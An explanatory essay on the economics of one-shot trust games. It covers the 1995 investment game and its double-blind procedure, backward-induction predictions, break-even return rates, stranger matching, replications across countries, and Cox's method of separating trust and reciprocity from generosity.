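# Trust between strangers in one-shot trust games, and why it declines when partners change every round

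## The trust game and what rational choice predicts

Economists use the trust game to measure how far people trust strangers and how far strangers live up to that trust. One player, the trustor, can send real money to the other, the trustee. The amount increases before it reaches the trustee, who then decides whether to return any of it. The version that later experimenters have copied most often is the investment game, which Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) introduced in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*.

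### One round of the game

Two strangers have $10 each. The trustor sends $5 and keeps $5. The experimenter triples the $5, so the trustee receives $15 and now has $25. The trustee can return any part of the $15, or none of it, and then the game is over. If the trustee returns nothing, the trustor leaves with $5 and the trustee with $25. If the trustee returns $5, the trustor is back to $10 and the trustee has $20. If the trustee returns $10, both leave with $15.

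The two players now have $30 between them, up from $20, whatever the trustee does. A trustor who sends all $10 raises the total to $40. *The Causal Effect of Market Priming on Trust* makes the general point that the amount sent determines the total, while the amount returned determines only how the players split it.

Experimenters try to rule out reasons for sending or returning money other than trust and trustworthiness. *Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019), a review of the method, describes the usual practice, in which experimenters assign roles and pairs at random, keep participants anonymous to each other, and have each pair play once. Without these precautions, sending money might not show trust. A trustor who expects to meet the trustee again might send $5 to start a profitable relationship, and a trustee might return money to protect a reputation. Berg and colleagues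 designed their experiment to exclude reputation, binding contracts and threats of punishment.

### Why selfish players send nothing

Game theorists solve this kind of game by backward induction, which starts with the last decision. The trustee makes that decision after receiving triple what the trustor sent. Each dollar returned costs the trustee a dollar, and there is no later round in which returning it could earn anything. A trustee who cares only about their own money therefore keeps everything, whether the trustor sent $1 or $10.

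The trustor can anticipate this, and so expects to end up with $10 minus whatever they send. The best choice is therefore to send nothing, and both players keep their original $10.

This outcome is the game's subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that each player's plan is the best one available at every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches. This condition makes a trustee's promise worthless. A trustee might want the trustor to believe that half the money will come back, but once the money has arrived, the trustee earns more by keeping it than by honouring the promise.

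Both players could do better than the predicted outcome. EconPort's *Investment Game*, a page in an online handbook of experimental economics, describes the zero outcome as "Pareto-inferior", meaning that another possible outcome would leave at least one player better off and neither worse off. In the example above, each player could have ended up with $15 instead of $10.

The argument assumes that each player cares only about their own money, and that both players know this about each other (and know that the other knows it). EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* states the second assumption as common knowledge of "self-regarding preferences". Neither assumption follows from rationality alone. A perfectly rational trustor who cares about other people might send $5 and expect nothing back, because the stranger would gain $15. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi raise this as a problem for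 treating the amount sent as a measure of trust.

The prediction that the trustor sends nothing depends just as much on common knowledge that both players are selfish. Suppose a selfish trustor suspects that some trustees aren't. If the trustor expects a fraction *q* of the tripled money to come back, sending *x* dollars gives an expected payoff of 10 − *x* + 3*qx*, which rises with *x* whenever *q* is above one third. The trustor should then send the full $10, at least if they don't mind risk. Money sent can therefore come from a kind trustor or from a selfish one who expects strangers to return enough of it.

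### The yes-or-no version and its break-even point

In an older form of the game, the trustor chooses only whether to trust. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi trace it to the economist David Kreps. In his version, both players get $0 if the trustor declines. If the trustor trusts and the trustee honours that trust, both get $10. If the trustee abuses it, the trustee gets $15 and the trustor loses $5.

Other payoffs work too if they keep the same order. The trustor must earn most when the trustee repays, least when the trustee betrays, and an amount in between by declining to trust. The trustee must earn most from betraying, less from repaying, and least when the trustor declines. By backward induction, the trustee would still betray, so the trustor still declines.

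When trustors can choose how much to send, experimenters can see how much they trust as well as whether they do. The trust rate is then the share of the endowment that trustors send, while in the yes-or-no version it is the share of trustors who trust. The yes-or-no version is coarser, but it allows an exact statement of when trusting pays.

Call the trustor's safe payoff *S*, the payoff after repayment *G* (good) and the payoff after betrayal *B* (bad). If a fraction *p* of trustees repay, trusting earns *pG* + (1 − *p*)*B* on average. Setting this equal to *S* and solving for *p* gives the break-even return rate:

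*p* = (*S* − *B*) / (*G* − *B*)

Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, credit this ratio to Snijders and Keren, who used it to measure the risk in trusting. In Bohnet and Zeckhauser's own game, the trustor received $10 for playing safe, $15 if the trustee repaid and $8 if the trustee betrayed. The break-even rate is (10 − 8) / (15 − 8) = 2/7, or about 29%. Trusting earns more on average than playing safe if more than that share of trustees repay.

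The break-even rate depends only on the payoffs, which vary widely between experiments. In *Repetition and Reputation*, Bohnet and Huck (2004) gave the trustor 50 cents for not trusting, 80 if trust was honored and 30 if it was abused, so the rate is 40%. In *Sustaining Cooperation in Trust Games*, Rigdon, McCabe and Smith (2007) used a game with a rate of 50%. In *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms*, Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004) made the trustor a buyer who pays first and the trustee a seller who may not ship the goods. A cheated buyer loses the whole stake, so trusting pays only if more than 70% of sellers ship.

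| Game | No trust | Trust, then repayment | Trust, then betrayal | Break-even return rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bohnet and Zeckhauser | 10 / 10 | 15 / 15 | 8 / 22 | 29% |
| Kreps | 0 / 0 | 10 / 10 | −5 / 15 | 33% |
| Bohnet and Huck | 50 / 10 | 80 / 40 | 30 / 90 | 40% |
| Rigdon and colleagues | 20 / 20 | 25 / 25 | 15 / 30 | 50% |
| Bolton and colleagues | 35 / 35 | 50 / 50 | 0 / 70 | 70% |

*Payoffs to trustor / trustee, in each game's own units.*

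The table shows why comparing raw trust rates across experiments can mislead. If 40% of trustors trust in a game that needs a return rate of 29%, that may reflect caution, but the same 40% would be bold in the buyer-seller game. The amount a trustee gives up by being honest also varies. It is 50 cents out of a possible 90 in Bohnet and Huck's game, and 5 out of 30 in Rigdon and colleagues' game.

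The payoffs also determine how easily generosity could be mistaken for trust. When a seller in Bolton and colleagues' game cheats, the pair gets 70 in total, the same as if the buyer had not bought, so a buyer who wants to make the pair richer has no reason to buy from a cheat. In Bohnet and Zeckhauser's game, by contrast, trust raises the total from 20 to 30 even if the trustee takes advantage of it.

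The break-even rate applies to a trustor who cares only about money and is indifferent to risk. Someone who dislikes risk, or especially dislikes betrayal, will want better odds. If trustees are selfish, the predicted return rate is zero, which is below the break-even rate in every row of the table, so the trustor is predicted not to trust regardless of the exact payoffs.

Rigdon and colleagues find a weakness in the prediction that no one will trust. In a population where no trustor ever trusts, a trustee who would repay earns exactly as much as one who would betray, because neither gets the chance. Selection therefore doesn't remove the would-be repayers, and their numbers can drift upward. If enough of them accumulate, a trustor who trusts will do better than the others. The all-selfish outcome is an equilibrium, but it isn't what biologists call evolutionarily stable, so in theory trust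 could get started.

### Playing again with someone new

People may send money only because the game is unfamiliar. Experimenters test this by having them play many rounds, but two people who play together repeatedly can build reputations with each other, which anonymity was meant to prevent. *Partners versus Strangers* (Andreoni and Croson, 2008) describes the standard solution, which is to re-pair the players after every round. The labels in the title come from Andreoni's 1988 work on public goods games, in which members of a group decide how much to pay into a common pot. He called players who stayed together "Partners" and players who changed groups every round "Strangers".

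Under partner matching, the same two people stay together for all rounds. Under stranger matching, the experimenter draws new pairs each round, usually at random, and the same two people can meet again by chance. Under perfect stranger matching, no pair meets twice.

The difference between ordinary and perfect strangers can matter. Ghidoni, Cleave and Suetens (2018), in *Perfect and Imperfect Strangers in Social Dilemmas*, tested it with ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate, and each earns more by defecting whatever the other does. Some participants changed partners within groups of four, with a one-in-three chance of meeting the same person again in the next round, and others within groups of six, with a one-in-five chance. The rest followed a "turnpike" schedule, under which nobody met the same partner twice and a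 player's past partners never met each other.

Cooperation averaged 30% in the groups of four, 16% in the groups of six and 18% under the turnpike schedule. The gap between the groups of four and the others was already about 20 percentage points in the first round, before players had any experience to react to. It seems that people in very small groups realize their behavior may affect how others treat them later. Repeated meetings are a bigger problem in a trust game if players keep their roles, because a group of four then has only two trustees, and the chance of meeting the same one again is one half.

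Perfect stranger matching is harder to arrange. If roles are fixed, ten rounds need at least ten trustors and ten trustees. The schedules are also hard to compute, and *A randomized tabu search-based approach for perfect stranger matching in economic experiments* (Both, Adam and colleagues, 2016) presents a search algorithm for finding them. Many experimenters settle for random re-pairing in a larger group.

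### Why repetition leaves the prediction at zero

Suppose everyone knows that there will be exactly ten rounds. Bolton and colleagues work through the logic for their buyers and sellers. In round ten the seller has nothing to gain from shipping, so the buyer doesn't buy. In round nine a seller might ship in the hope of winning business in round ten, but the buyer won't buy then anyway, so the seller doesn't ship and the buyer doesn't buy. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so selfish players who know each other to be selfish never trade.

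The argument applies whether players keep the same partner or change partners every round. It is shorter under the turnpike schedule because nothing a trustee does in one round can affect any later partner. Each round is therefore a one-shot game, in which rational choice predicts that the investor sends nothing and the trustee returns nothing.

The prediction is fragile for partners, as Bolton and colleagues point out. Kreps and three co-authors showed in 1982, for the prisoner's dilemma, that even a small suspicion that the other player enjoys cooperating can lead selfish players to cooperate until the last few rounds. In the market, selfish sellers would ship in order to pass for honest ones. But this works only if the next buyer can see what the seller did last time, and strangers can't. Buyers dealing with strangers would therefore trust only if they believed that more than 70% of sellers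 were honest, which is the break-even share in this game.

Duffy, Xie and Lee show in *Social Norms, Information and Trust among Strangers* (2011) that full trust among randomly paired strangers can be an equilibrium if the game has no fixed end, but not if everyone knows which round is last.

### Two puzzles

Real players depart from the rational choice prediction in the first round. In the 1995 investment game, 30 of 32 trustors sent money to a stranger who could keep all of it.

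When partners change every round, trust declines. Rigdon and colleagues re-paired trustors and trustees at random for twenty rounds, and the trust rate fell from 51% in the first five rounds to 27% in the last five. They hadn't told the players how many rounds there would be, which if anything should have kept trust up. Among Bohnet and Huck's strangers, the trust rate started lower and fell less, from 32% in the first ten rounds to 23% in the next ten. The decline needs explaining, because each new partner is as much a stranger as the first.

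Explaining why people share at first tends to make it harder to explain why they later share less, and vice versa. A taste for fairness would explain why people share in round one, but not why they share less in round twenty. Slow learning would explain the decline if players take time to see that the selfish choice earns more, but it explains the trustees' behavior much less well. A trustee needs no foresight to see that keeping the money earns more, yet in Bohnet and Huck's first ten rounds, 30% of the trustees who had the chance to keep it gave some back.

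## The first investment game and its replications

Berg and colleagues ran the 1995 investment game with undergraduates at the University of Minnesota. They excluded reputation, contracts and punishment to test whether trust is a "primitive", the economists' term for a basic disposition that a model of behavior should start from.

The experiment had 32 pairs, with trustors in one room and trustees in another. Each player started with a $10 fee for showing up, and trustors could send any whole number of dollars from it.

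### The double-blind procedure

In most experiments that promise anonymity, the players can't identify each other but the experimenter can see who did what. A student may then act generously to avoid looking greedy in front of a professor, a motive unrelated to trust. Berg and colleagues used a double-blind procedure, so the experimenters couldn't link decisions to people either.

Jiang, Lunawat and Shapiro (2015) copied the procedure for a replication and described it in *The impact of financial histories on individuals and societies*. Trustors report to room A and trustees to room B. In each room, the experimenters randomly pick one participant as a monitor, who checks that the experimenters follow their instructions. The trustors then go one at a time to a private area, where each takes a random envelope containing $10 and a marked key. Each trustor leaves whatever amount they want to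 send in the envelope and pockets the key and the rest of the money.

The room A monitor carries the envelopes to a recorder in the hallway, who writes down the amount in each one and triples it. The room B monitor then takes the envelopes to the trustees. One at a time, each trustee picks a random envelope in private, takes out the money they want to keep, collects their own $10 and leaves the building. The envelopes go back through the recorder into lettered mailboxes. Each trustor goes alone to a third room, opens the mailbox that fits their key, takes out the money and drops the key in a box.

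At the end, the experimenters know how much money was sent and returned in envelope C, for example, but not who held the key to mailbox C, so neither player can impress them. This removes the personal consequences of how a choice looks, but participants may still think about how their choices look because they know someone will read the amounts.

### What trustors sent and what came back

The 32 trustors sent $5.16 on average, or 52% of the endowment, and EconPort lists every amount:

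| Amount sent | $0 | $1 | $2 | $3 | $4 | $5 | $6 | $7 | $8 | $9 | $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of trustors | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The amounts sent covered nearly the whole range, so the trustors evidently did not agree on the right thing to do. Fourteen sent more than half of their money to a stranger, including five who sent all of it. Two sent nothing, as predicted for selfish players.

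The trustees split more sharply. Twenty-eight of them received more than $3, meaning that their trustor had sent more than the $1 minimum. Of these, 12 returned nothing or $1, which is at or close to what selfishness predicts. Roughly as many returned more than the trustor had sent. EconPort reports 12 such trustees, while *Reciprocal Motives*, a later paper on the same kind of game, reports 11. The remaining four or five returned more than $1 but no more than the trustor had sent.

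Accounts of the average payback also disagree. EconPort gives $4.56 in one place, but it also reports that the average trustor had a net loss of $0.50 and that the average payback rose by $1.80, to $6.46, in a follow-up treatment. Both the loss and the increase imply an average payback of $4.66, so the $4.56 looks like a misprint.

Trustees returned about 30% of the tripled money, just under the one-third needed to break even, so senders lost an average of about ten cents per dollar sent.

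On average, trustors who sent $5 or $10 made money and the others lost it. The six who sent $5 got back an average of $7.17, and the five who sent $10 got back $10.20. Together these 11 sent $80 and received $94. The other trustors sent $85 and received about $55, or 65 cents on the dollar. Perhaps trustees saw $5 and $10 as clear gestures and $3 as a token one. But with five or six people at each amount, one or two unusually generous trustees could produce the same pattern.

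Later experiments also typically found a near-zero return. Ashraf and colleagues (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, quote Colin Camerer's 2003 survey of the field, which describes a return to trust of around zero as "fairly robust". They point out that if people sent money purely as an investment, they would have to be making the same bad investment again and again. This is a problem for the selfish model if it assumes that trustors correctly expect strangers to return enough, because on average strangers return slightly too little. Some trustors must be too optimistic or care about something other than their own payoff. One possibility is generosity, which Cox's three games separate from trust.

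### Showing new players what earlier players did

The trust rate may have been high because trustors hadn't thought about the trustees. Berg and colleagues tested this with a second treatment, called social history. They ran the game with 28 new pairs and included in everyone's instructions a summary of what the first 32 pairs had done.

Berg and colleagues thought the report on earlier play could either encourage or discourage people from sending and returning money. It showed that many trustees had kept everything, which might put trustors off, but also that trustors who sent $5 or $10 had come out ahead on average, which might encourage them. Trustees could take the report as permission to keep the money, since so many others had, or as a sign that people who received $5 or $10 usually gave a decent amount back. Berg and colleagues drew on the sociologist James Coleman's account of norms,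 in which a person can absorb a group's norm so thoroughly that it works without any outside sanction. Because the participants all attended the same university, a report on what their fellow students did might strengthen such a norm.

| | No history | Social history |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 32 | 28 |
| Trustors who sent nothing | 2 | 3 |
| Average sent | $5.16 | $5.36 |
| Average payback | $4.66 | $6.46 |
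| Average gain or loss from sending | −$0.50 | +$1.10 |
| Share of the tripled money returned | 30% | 40% |
| Average payback on $5 | $7.17 | $7.14 |
| Average payback on $10 | $10.20 | $13.17 |
| Trustees who returned $0 or $1 | 12 of 28 | 6 of 24 |
| Trustees who returned more than the trustor sent | 11 or 12 of 28 | 13 of 24 |

*The last two rows count only trustees whose trustor sent more than $1.*

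Trustors barely changed how much they sent. They chose $5 or $10 about half of the time, up from about a third, but this shift wasn't statistically significant. Trustees changed more. They returned 40% of the tripled money, which took trust from slightly unprofitable to clearly profitable. Their paybacks also followed the amounts sent more closely, and this change was statistically significant. The rise in their average payback was significant only at the 10% level.

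It is odd that the trustees were the ones who changed, because a selfish trustee has nothing to learn from the report. Keeping the money pays best whatever earlier players did. If the rise in returns was real, it suggests that trustees cared about what people like them normally do. The trustors' response also counts against the idea that they had overlooked the risk, since they sent as much as before even after reading that 12 of 28 trustees had returned next to nothing.

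It is doubtful that the social history report reliably makes people more trustworthy. Jiang and colleagues first reanalyzed the 1995 data using entropy, which is zero when everyone makes the same choice and rises as choices spread out. With the report, entropy fell from 3.14 to 2.88 for the amounts sent and from 3.09 to 2.71 for the shares returned. Both drops were statistically significant, so the report did seem to pull people toward common choices in 1995.

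The researchers then ran two chains of five sessions, one in Montreal in 2007 and the other in Irvine, California, in 2015. Each session had nine new pairs. The first group in each chain saw no history, and each later group saw a report on the session just before it.

In Montreal, the average amount sent rose along the chain from $4.67 in the first session to $7.00 in the fifth, and the share returned rose from 24% to 41%. In Irvine, the average amount sent dropped from about $5 in the first session to $2.67 in the second, and recovered only to $4.11 by the fifth. Trustees there also returned less in the second and third sessions than in the first. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the Irvine trustees took the first session's results as evidence that trustees weren't expected to be trustworthy.

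The first report of past play did not produce a statistically significant change in the average amount sent or returned, or in the spread of amounts sent, in either city. That isn't surprising with nine pairs per session, since a single trustor who sends $10 instead of nothing raises the average by $1.11. The safest reading is that the 1995 effect of social history on trustees is unconfirmed, and that a report of past play can lower amounts as well as raise them. The basic result held up much better. In the two sessions without a history, trustors sent close to what the Minnesota students had sent, even though Jiang and colleagues gave them $10 to play with on top of a show-up fee that was never at risk.

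### Did trustors misunderstand the game?

Some trustors might send money because tripling sounds good, without realizing that the trustee gains by keeping everything. The social history treatment is only indirect evidence against this, because its report was a table of numbers that a trustor could skim.

Ortmann, Fitzgerald and Boeing (2000), in *Trust, Reciprocity, and Social History: A Re-examination*, tried harder to make trustors think. They changed how they presented the earlier results, for example by supplementing tables like those in the 1995 report with graphs of the proportion that trustees had returned. They also gave some trustors a questionnaire designed to make them think about what the trustee would do and why. None of these treatments reduced the amount sent, which surprised them, and earlier results that had suggested otherwise failed to replicate. They concluded that the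 1995 findings are robust to this kind of change.

A questionnaire that prompted trustors to think ahead did not reduce trust, which suggests that trust does not come mainly from failing to think ahead, though a questionnaire can't force anyone to reason. A trustor who does think ahead may also still send money because they doubt that all trustees are selfish.

In the instructions, experimenters usually tell trustors that they can "send" money and trustees that they can "send back" some of it. A phrase like "send back" may hint at what a decent person is supposed to do. Page and Putterman (2012), in *An Uninterpreted Spatial Version of the Trust Game*, built a game with the same payoffs that avoids these words.

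In their version, players only pick lines and dots on a diagram, and no money is sent, tripled or returned. The trustor highlights one horizontal line in a triangle of dots inside the diagram, and the trustee circles one dot on that line. Each player earns $1 for each grid width of horizontal distance between the circled dot and their own side of the diagram. Highlighting the third line from the top, for instance, is equivalent to sending $2. The trustee can then choose any split of $24 between $8 for the trustor and $16 for themselves, equivalent to returning nothing, and $14 for the trustor and $10 for themselves, equivalent to returning all $6.

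Page and Putterman compared this spatial version with a conventional one, which used the usual words more heavily than the 1995 instructions had. They recruited 64 Brown University students for each game, kept both games double-blind, and had everyone do four practice exercises first. In the conventional version, 19 trustors sent the full $10 and only 2 sent nothing. In the spatial version, 12 chose the equivalent of sending everything and 11 the equivalent of sending nothing.

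The words, or something that came with them, matter a lot for trustors. About a third of trustors picked the selfish solution in the spatial version, compared with about 6% in the conventional one. Page and Putterman think these trustors taught themselves the logic of the game from the diagram. They can't be sure the missing words were responsible, because the spatial version also replaced amounts of money with a picture. The picture might make the trustee's temptation easier to see, or make the game feel like a puzzle with a correct answer. They designed a third game with both the diagram and the words, which could help separate these effects, but left its discussion for later.

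This limits how far the result from Ortmann and colleagues extends. Prompts and graphs inside a conventional trust game don't reduce trust, but removing the conventional description does seem to, at least for a large minority. The finding that nearly everyone sends something probably depends a good deal on how experimenters describe the game. Most trustors, about two thirds, still gave up money in the spatial version.

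Trustees behaved much the same in both. Page and Putterman found reciprocity about as often without the suggestive words as with them. Confusion was never a very good explanation for trustees anyway, especially in the 1995 procedure, where a trustee stood alone with an envelope of cash and decided how much of it to pocket. (Whether confusion can explain why giving falls over many rounds is another question, and researchers have studied it mostly with public goods games.)

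### What 162 replications found

A single experiment with 32 pairs can't show whether Minnesota students were unusual. In *Trust games*, Johnson and Mislin (2011) compared 162 replications of the investment game, with more than 23,000 participants, to find out which features of an experiment change behavior.

Johnson and Mislin explain their method in an earlier working paper, *Cultures of Kindness*. They searched papers that cited the 1995 experiment, several databases of articles and dissertations, and two large collections of unpublished economics papers. The unpublished work matters because journals may prefer striking results, so published papers alone could overstate how much people trust. At that stage they had 65 papers, which reported 84 replications in 29 countries with 11,913 participants.

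The analysis left out the coarser yes-or-no games. For each replication, it recorded the average trust rate and the average share of the available money that trustees returned. Because it used only averages, it can compare experiments but can't show what kind of individual trusts more.

The average amount sent varied widely between replications. Johnson and Mislin mention a 2000 study by Gneezy and colleagues in which trustors sent 31% of their endowment, and a 1998 study by Koford in which they sent 76%. The 52% sent in the 1995 experiment falls between them, and all three figures are well above the predicted zero. In the working paper, Johnson and Mislin estimate that differences in experimental procedure account for about 40% of the variation in trust between replications and about 30% of the variation in trustworthiness. Comparing trust in two countries is therefore risky unless the experimenters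 in both places used the same procedures.

According to the highlights of *Trust games*, trustors in the full set of 162 send less when payment is random, which usually means that the experimenter draws lots to decide which participants or decisions to pay for. They also send less when they play against a simulated partner. The second result fits the idea that trustors respond to another person, who could benefit from the money or choose to repay it. It fits less well with the idea that they see only a chance to triple their money, because a program can offer the same chance. How strongly the result supports the first idea depends on whether trustors knew or suspected that their partner was not a person.

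Trust is a worse bet when the experimenter doubles the money sent instead of tripling it. The trustor needs half of the multiplied money back to break even, instead of a third, and trustees tend to return a smaller share when the multiplier is lower. Experimenters who cut the multiplier from three to two to save money therefore also reduce the incentive to trust.

Trustees also return less when participants play both roles in the same experiment. Johnson and Mislin describe this design as another change that researchers make for convenience, often assuming it won't affect the results. Trustees who have also been trustors may return less because they feel they have already been generous, or because they think the other person will be paid as a trustee elsewhere.

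Students return less than other people do, and most of the early evidence comes from students. If anything, that evidence underestimates how trustworthy strangers are. In the 1995 experiment, Minnesota students returned about 30% of the money, slightly less than trustors needed to break even, and non-students might well have returned more.

The double-blind procedure made no significant difference to behavior. Page and Putterman note that some critics had worried such elaborate secrecy might suggest to participants that the experimenters expected them to be selfish. Others might worry that experiments without it exaggerate trust, because participants want to look good. Neither effect shows up across the replications, so later experimenters probably didn't need the keys, envelopes and mailboxes used in 1995. The many simpler, computerized versions of the game can therefore be compared with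 the original.

Replications also differ in whether the trustee gets an endowment. In the 1995 game, both players started with $10. Many later experimenters gave the trustee nothing, which Johnson and Mislin suppose was to save money. A trustor who has $10 and faces a person with $0 may send something just to make their amounts more equal. The original design avoids this problem because both players start with the same amount, so sending any money puts the trustee ahead.

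### Differences between countries

Johnson and Mislin also found what they describe as robust evidence that trustors in Africa send less than trustors in North America. In their working paper, they examined features of countries that might explain such differences. After they adjusted for differences in procedure, these features were correlated with trustworthiness but not with trust. Where a country's ethnic diversity or income inequality was one standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) higher, average trustworthiness was about a third of a standard deviation lower. They report that the link between diversity and trustworthiness disappears in countries where competitive markets are more widespread.

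These are correlations across 29 countries, and the researchers chose which national statistics to try, so they are much weaker evidence than a difference between randomly assigned treatments. Still, they suggest that strangers' trustworthiness varies with their society more than people's willingness to trust them does. If so, sending about the same amount could be wise in one country and foolish in another.

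Surveys don't settle how much people trust strangers. The World Values Survey asks people in many countries whether most people can be trusted, and researchers often use the answers to measure a country's trust. Johnson and Mislin cite a 2000 study by Glaeser and colleagues in which the answers correlated with how trustworthy people were in the laboratory but not with how much they trusted, and a 2003 study by Fehr and colleagues that found the opposite using similar questions. Survey respondents also have nothing at stake and may be thinking of neighbors rather than strangers.

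### Would people still share if more money were at stake?

Ten dollars isn't much, and perhaps people trust strangers only when little money is at risk. Johnson and Mislin cite some evidence that the amount matters. In a study in rural Bangladesh, Johansson-Stenman and colleagues (2005) found that trust fell as stakes rose. In lottery experiments without a second player, Holt and Laury (2002) found that people became more averse to risk as the amounts grew. Sending money to a stranger is also a gamble, so trustors could send a smaller share at higher stakes because losing it would hurt more, without becoming more selfish or thinking worse of strangers.

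Johnson and Mislin adjusted the endowments in their data for purchasing power to compare stakes across countries. In their summary of what changes behavior, they list payment method, simulated partners, the multiplier, roles, student participants and region, but not the size of the endowment.

People trust less when only some participants, chosen at random, are paid, which also goes against the low-stakes explanation. Random payment makes each decision worth less on average, so people should trust more under it if they trust because little is at stake. The comparison is imperfect because random payment also adds chance to an already risky decision.

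Within a single experiment, the 1995 data allow a rough check of how stakes affect trustees, because those who received $30 (a tripled $10) had twice as much to lose by being generous as those who received $15 (a tripled $5). Without a social history, trustees returned 48% of the $15 and 34% of the $30. With a social history, they returned 48% and 44%. Trustees may therefore tend to return a smaller share of a larger sum, but in both treatments those holding $30 returned more dollars than those holding $15. They gave an average of at least $10 in cash to someone who could never find out who they were.

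## Cox's three games: separating trust and reciprocity from generosity

The 1995 investment game measures how much people send and return, but not why. Some trustors might send money even if they expected nothing back. A trustee who holds $25 while the trustor holds $5 might return money to repay the trustor's confidence, or might dislike the gap and would have shared as much if it had come about by luck. So the amounts sent and returned may reflect generosity rather than trust or reciprocity.

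Cox (2004), in *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, argued that economists had drawn conclusions about both motives from experiments that couldn't distinguish either one from generosity. To separate the motives, Cox ran the investment game alongside two others, each of which removes one player's decision.

### Removing one decision at a time

Cox ran all three games at the University of Arizona in November 2000, with different students in each. Thirty-two pairs played the investment game by the 1995 rules, again under a double-blind procedure.

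In Cox's "treatment B", 30 trustors had the same choice and the same tripling, but the other player could not return anything, so nobody could send money in the hope of getting some back. Economists call this a dictator game, because one player decides and the other has to accept the result.

The windfall game, or "Treatment C", kept only the trustee's decision. Cox gave each of 32 pairs the amounts that a pair in the investment game held after the trustor had decided. If a trustor sent $5, one player in the matching windfall pair started with $5 and the other with $25, and the richer player could hand over up to $15. Cox told the players how the two starting amounts were related, but not that another student's choice had produced them. A player who knew that might have wanted to repay one stranger's kindness by being kind to another.

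| | Investment game | Gift game | Windfall game | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average sent | $5.97 | $3.63 | – | $2.34 (trust) |
| Average returned | $4.94 | – | $2.06 | $2.88 (reciprocity) |

By this subtraction, trust accounts for 39% of what trustors sent and generosity for the other 61%. Reciprocity accounts for 58% of what trustees returned, and they would have shared the other 42% anyway.

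In the gift game, 19 of 30 trustors sent money to a stranger who couldn't repay it, at a cost of 33 cents for each dollar the stranger received. In the windfall game, giving a dollar cost a full dollar, and 13 of the 26 players who had money to give still gave some. Trustors were much more likely to send everything when the other player could send money back. Thirteen of 32 sent all $10 in the investment game, compared with 4 of 30 in the gift game.

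The evidence for trust is stronger than the evidence for reciprocity. Cox compared the amounts sent using three statistical tests. In each test, a difference this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time if trustors behaved the same way in both games. For the amounts returned, the chances were about 2%, 6% and 22%. The difference in returns came mostly from trustees who had received a lot. Of the 13 who received $30 (a tripled $10), five returned at least $10, compared with only one of the 13 matching windfall players.

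The subtraction depends on how Cox defines trust. Suppose a trustor cares about both players' money and would choose to give $3 in the gift game. If the same person sends $6 in the investment game and gets nothing back, they would have preferred the outcome of sending $3. They must therefore expect something in return, and Cox counts only the extra $3, which they put at risk, as trust. Likewise, a trustee shows reciprocity only by returning more than they would have shared from a windfall. But each person played only one of Cox's games, so the subtraction works on averages and can't show which trustors trusted.

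### Several games with the same people

Ashraf et al. had 359 students in Moscow, Cape Town and Boston each play several games, to check whether people who give more in dictator games also send more in the trust game. Each student split 100 currency units with someone who had nothing, once in an ordinary dictator game and once in a version that tripled the gift. They also played the trust game, either as trustor or as trustee, and chose between gambles and sure amounts. Trustors wrote down how much they expected to get back, and trustees decided in advance how much to return for each possible amount.

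In the United States, 100 units were worth $100, though the researchers paid only one randomly chosen pair for each game. Trustors sent 45 units on average and trustees returned 27% of what they received. People gave 24 units in the tripled dictator game. By Cox's subtraction method, generosity would account for 53% of the money sent, not far from his 61%.

Ashraf et al. used regressions instead of that subtraction to estimate how much of the variation in amounts sent each motive explains. Personal characteristics such as age, risk attitudes and country explained 15% of it. Adding what each trustor gave in the tripled dictator game raised this to 31%, adding instead what each trustor expected to get back raised it to 58%, and adding both raised it to 62%. In that last regression, a trustor who expected trustees to return one percentage point more sent about one unit more, and a trustor who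 gave one unit more as a dictator sent about 0.4 units more.

Ashraf et al. and Cox agree that trustors act on both generosity and expectations. Their different conclusions about which matters more are compatible, because Cox measures how much each contributes to the average transfer and Ashraf et al. measure how well each explains differences between people. If nearly everyone gives away a similar amount, generosity can make up more than half of the average transfer and still explain little about why one person sends $3 and another $9.

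Generosity also helps explain why people keep sending money when it doesn't pay. Of the 159 trustors who sent anything, only 36% expected to make a profit, and 38% expected to get back less than they had sent. Ashraf et al. conclude that people enjoy trusting and being kind to strangers. Their evidence that people enjoy trusting itself is weaker, because it rests on a positive constant in the regression. That constant describes a trustor who scores zero on every other variable, which is impossible because the age group variable runs from 1 to 6.

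Cox attributes most of what trustees return to reciprocity, whereas Ashraf et al. find that unconditional kindness explains most of what can be explained and that reciprocity plays a small role. Ashraf et al. looked for reciprocity in the share that trustees returned. This share rises as trustees receive more, which many economists had taken as a sign that trustees reward larger gestures of trust.

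A trustee who only wants equal payoffs would produce the same rise. In this version of the game, the trustee starts with nothing. If the trustor sends 10 units, the trustee has 30 and the trustor has 90, so a trustee who wants equal payoffs would return nothing. If the trustor sends 50, the trustee has 150 and the trustor has 50, so the trustee would return 50, a third of the amount received. If the trustor sends all 100, the trustee would return half. Ashraf et al. used each trustee's decision in the dictator game to predict what a person with that taste for sharing would return. Once they included this prediction, the amount received no longer had a significant effect.

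This is good evidence that a rising share doesn't prove reciprocity, but it doesn't show that reciprocity is unimportant. A trustee who rewards trust by always returning a third, whatever the amount, would show no rise, and the regression would misclassify that person as unreciprocal. Cox's windfall game would detect this reciprocity because it tests whether the trustor's choice affects returns at all. Even with every variable included, the regressions explain only about 24% of the variation in how much trustees return.

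Average choices did not differ significantly among the three countries in any of the three games. The largest gap was within South Africa, where white trustors sent 52 units and nonwhite trustors sent 33.

### Problems with subtracting

Cox's method treats the amount a trustor sends as a gift plus an extra amount sent out of trust. Ashraf et al. found 24 trustors who sent less in the trust game than they gave in the tripled dictator game, so subtracting the gift would give them a negative amount of trust.

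One of Cox's referees had described how this could happen. A person might happily give $5 to someone who can't return anything, but feel angry or betrayed if someone who could share the profit keeps it all. Fear of that feeling (a form of betrayal aversion) would make the person send less when the other player has a choice. Cox replied that this makes the test stricter, since trustors who send more in the investment game must be confident enough to overcome the fear as well. That is a good defense of the claim that trust exists, but it also means that $2.34 may understate how much expected returns move people, so the 39% shouldn't be taken as a precise share. The amount anyone can send is also capped at $10. Four of the 30 trustors in the gift game gave the full amount, and people like them couldn't send more in the investment game however much they trusted the trustee.

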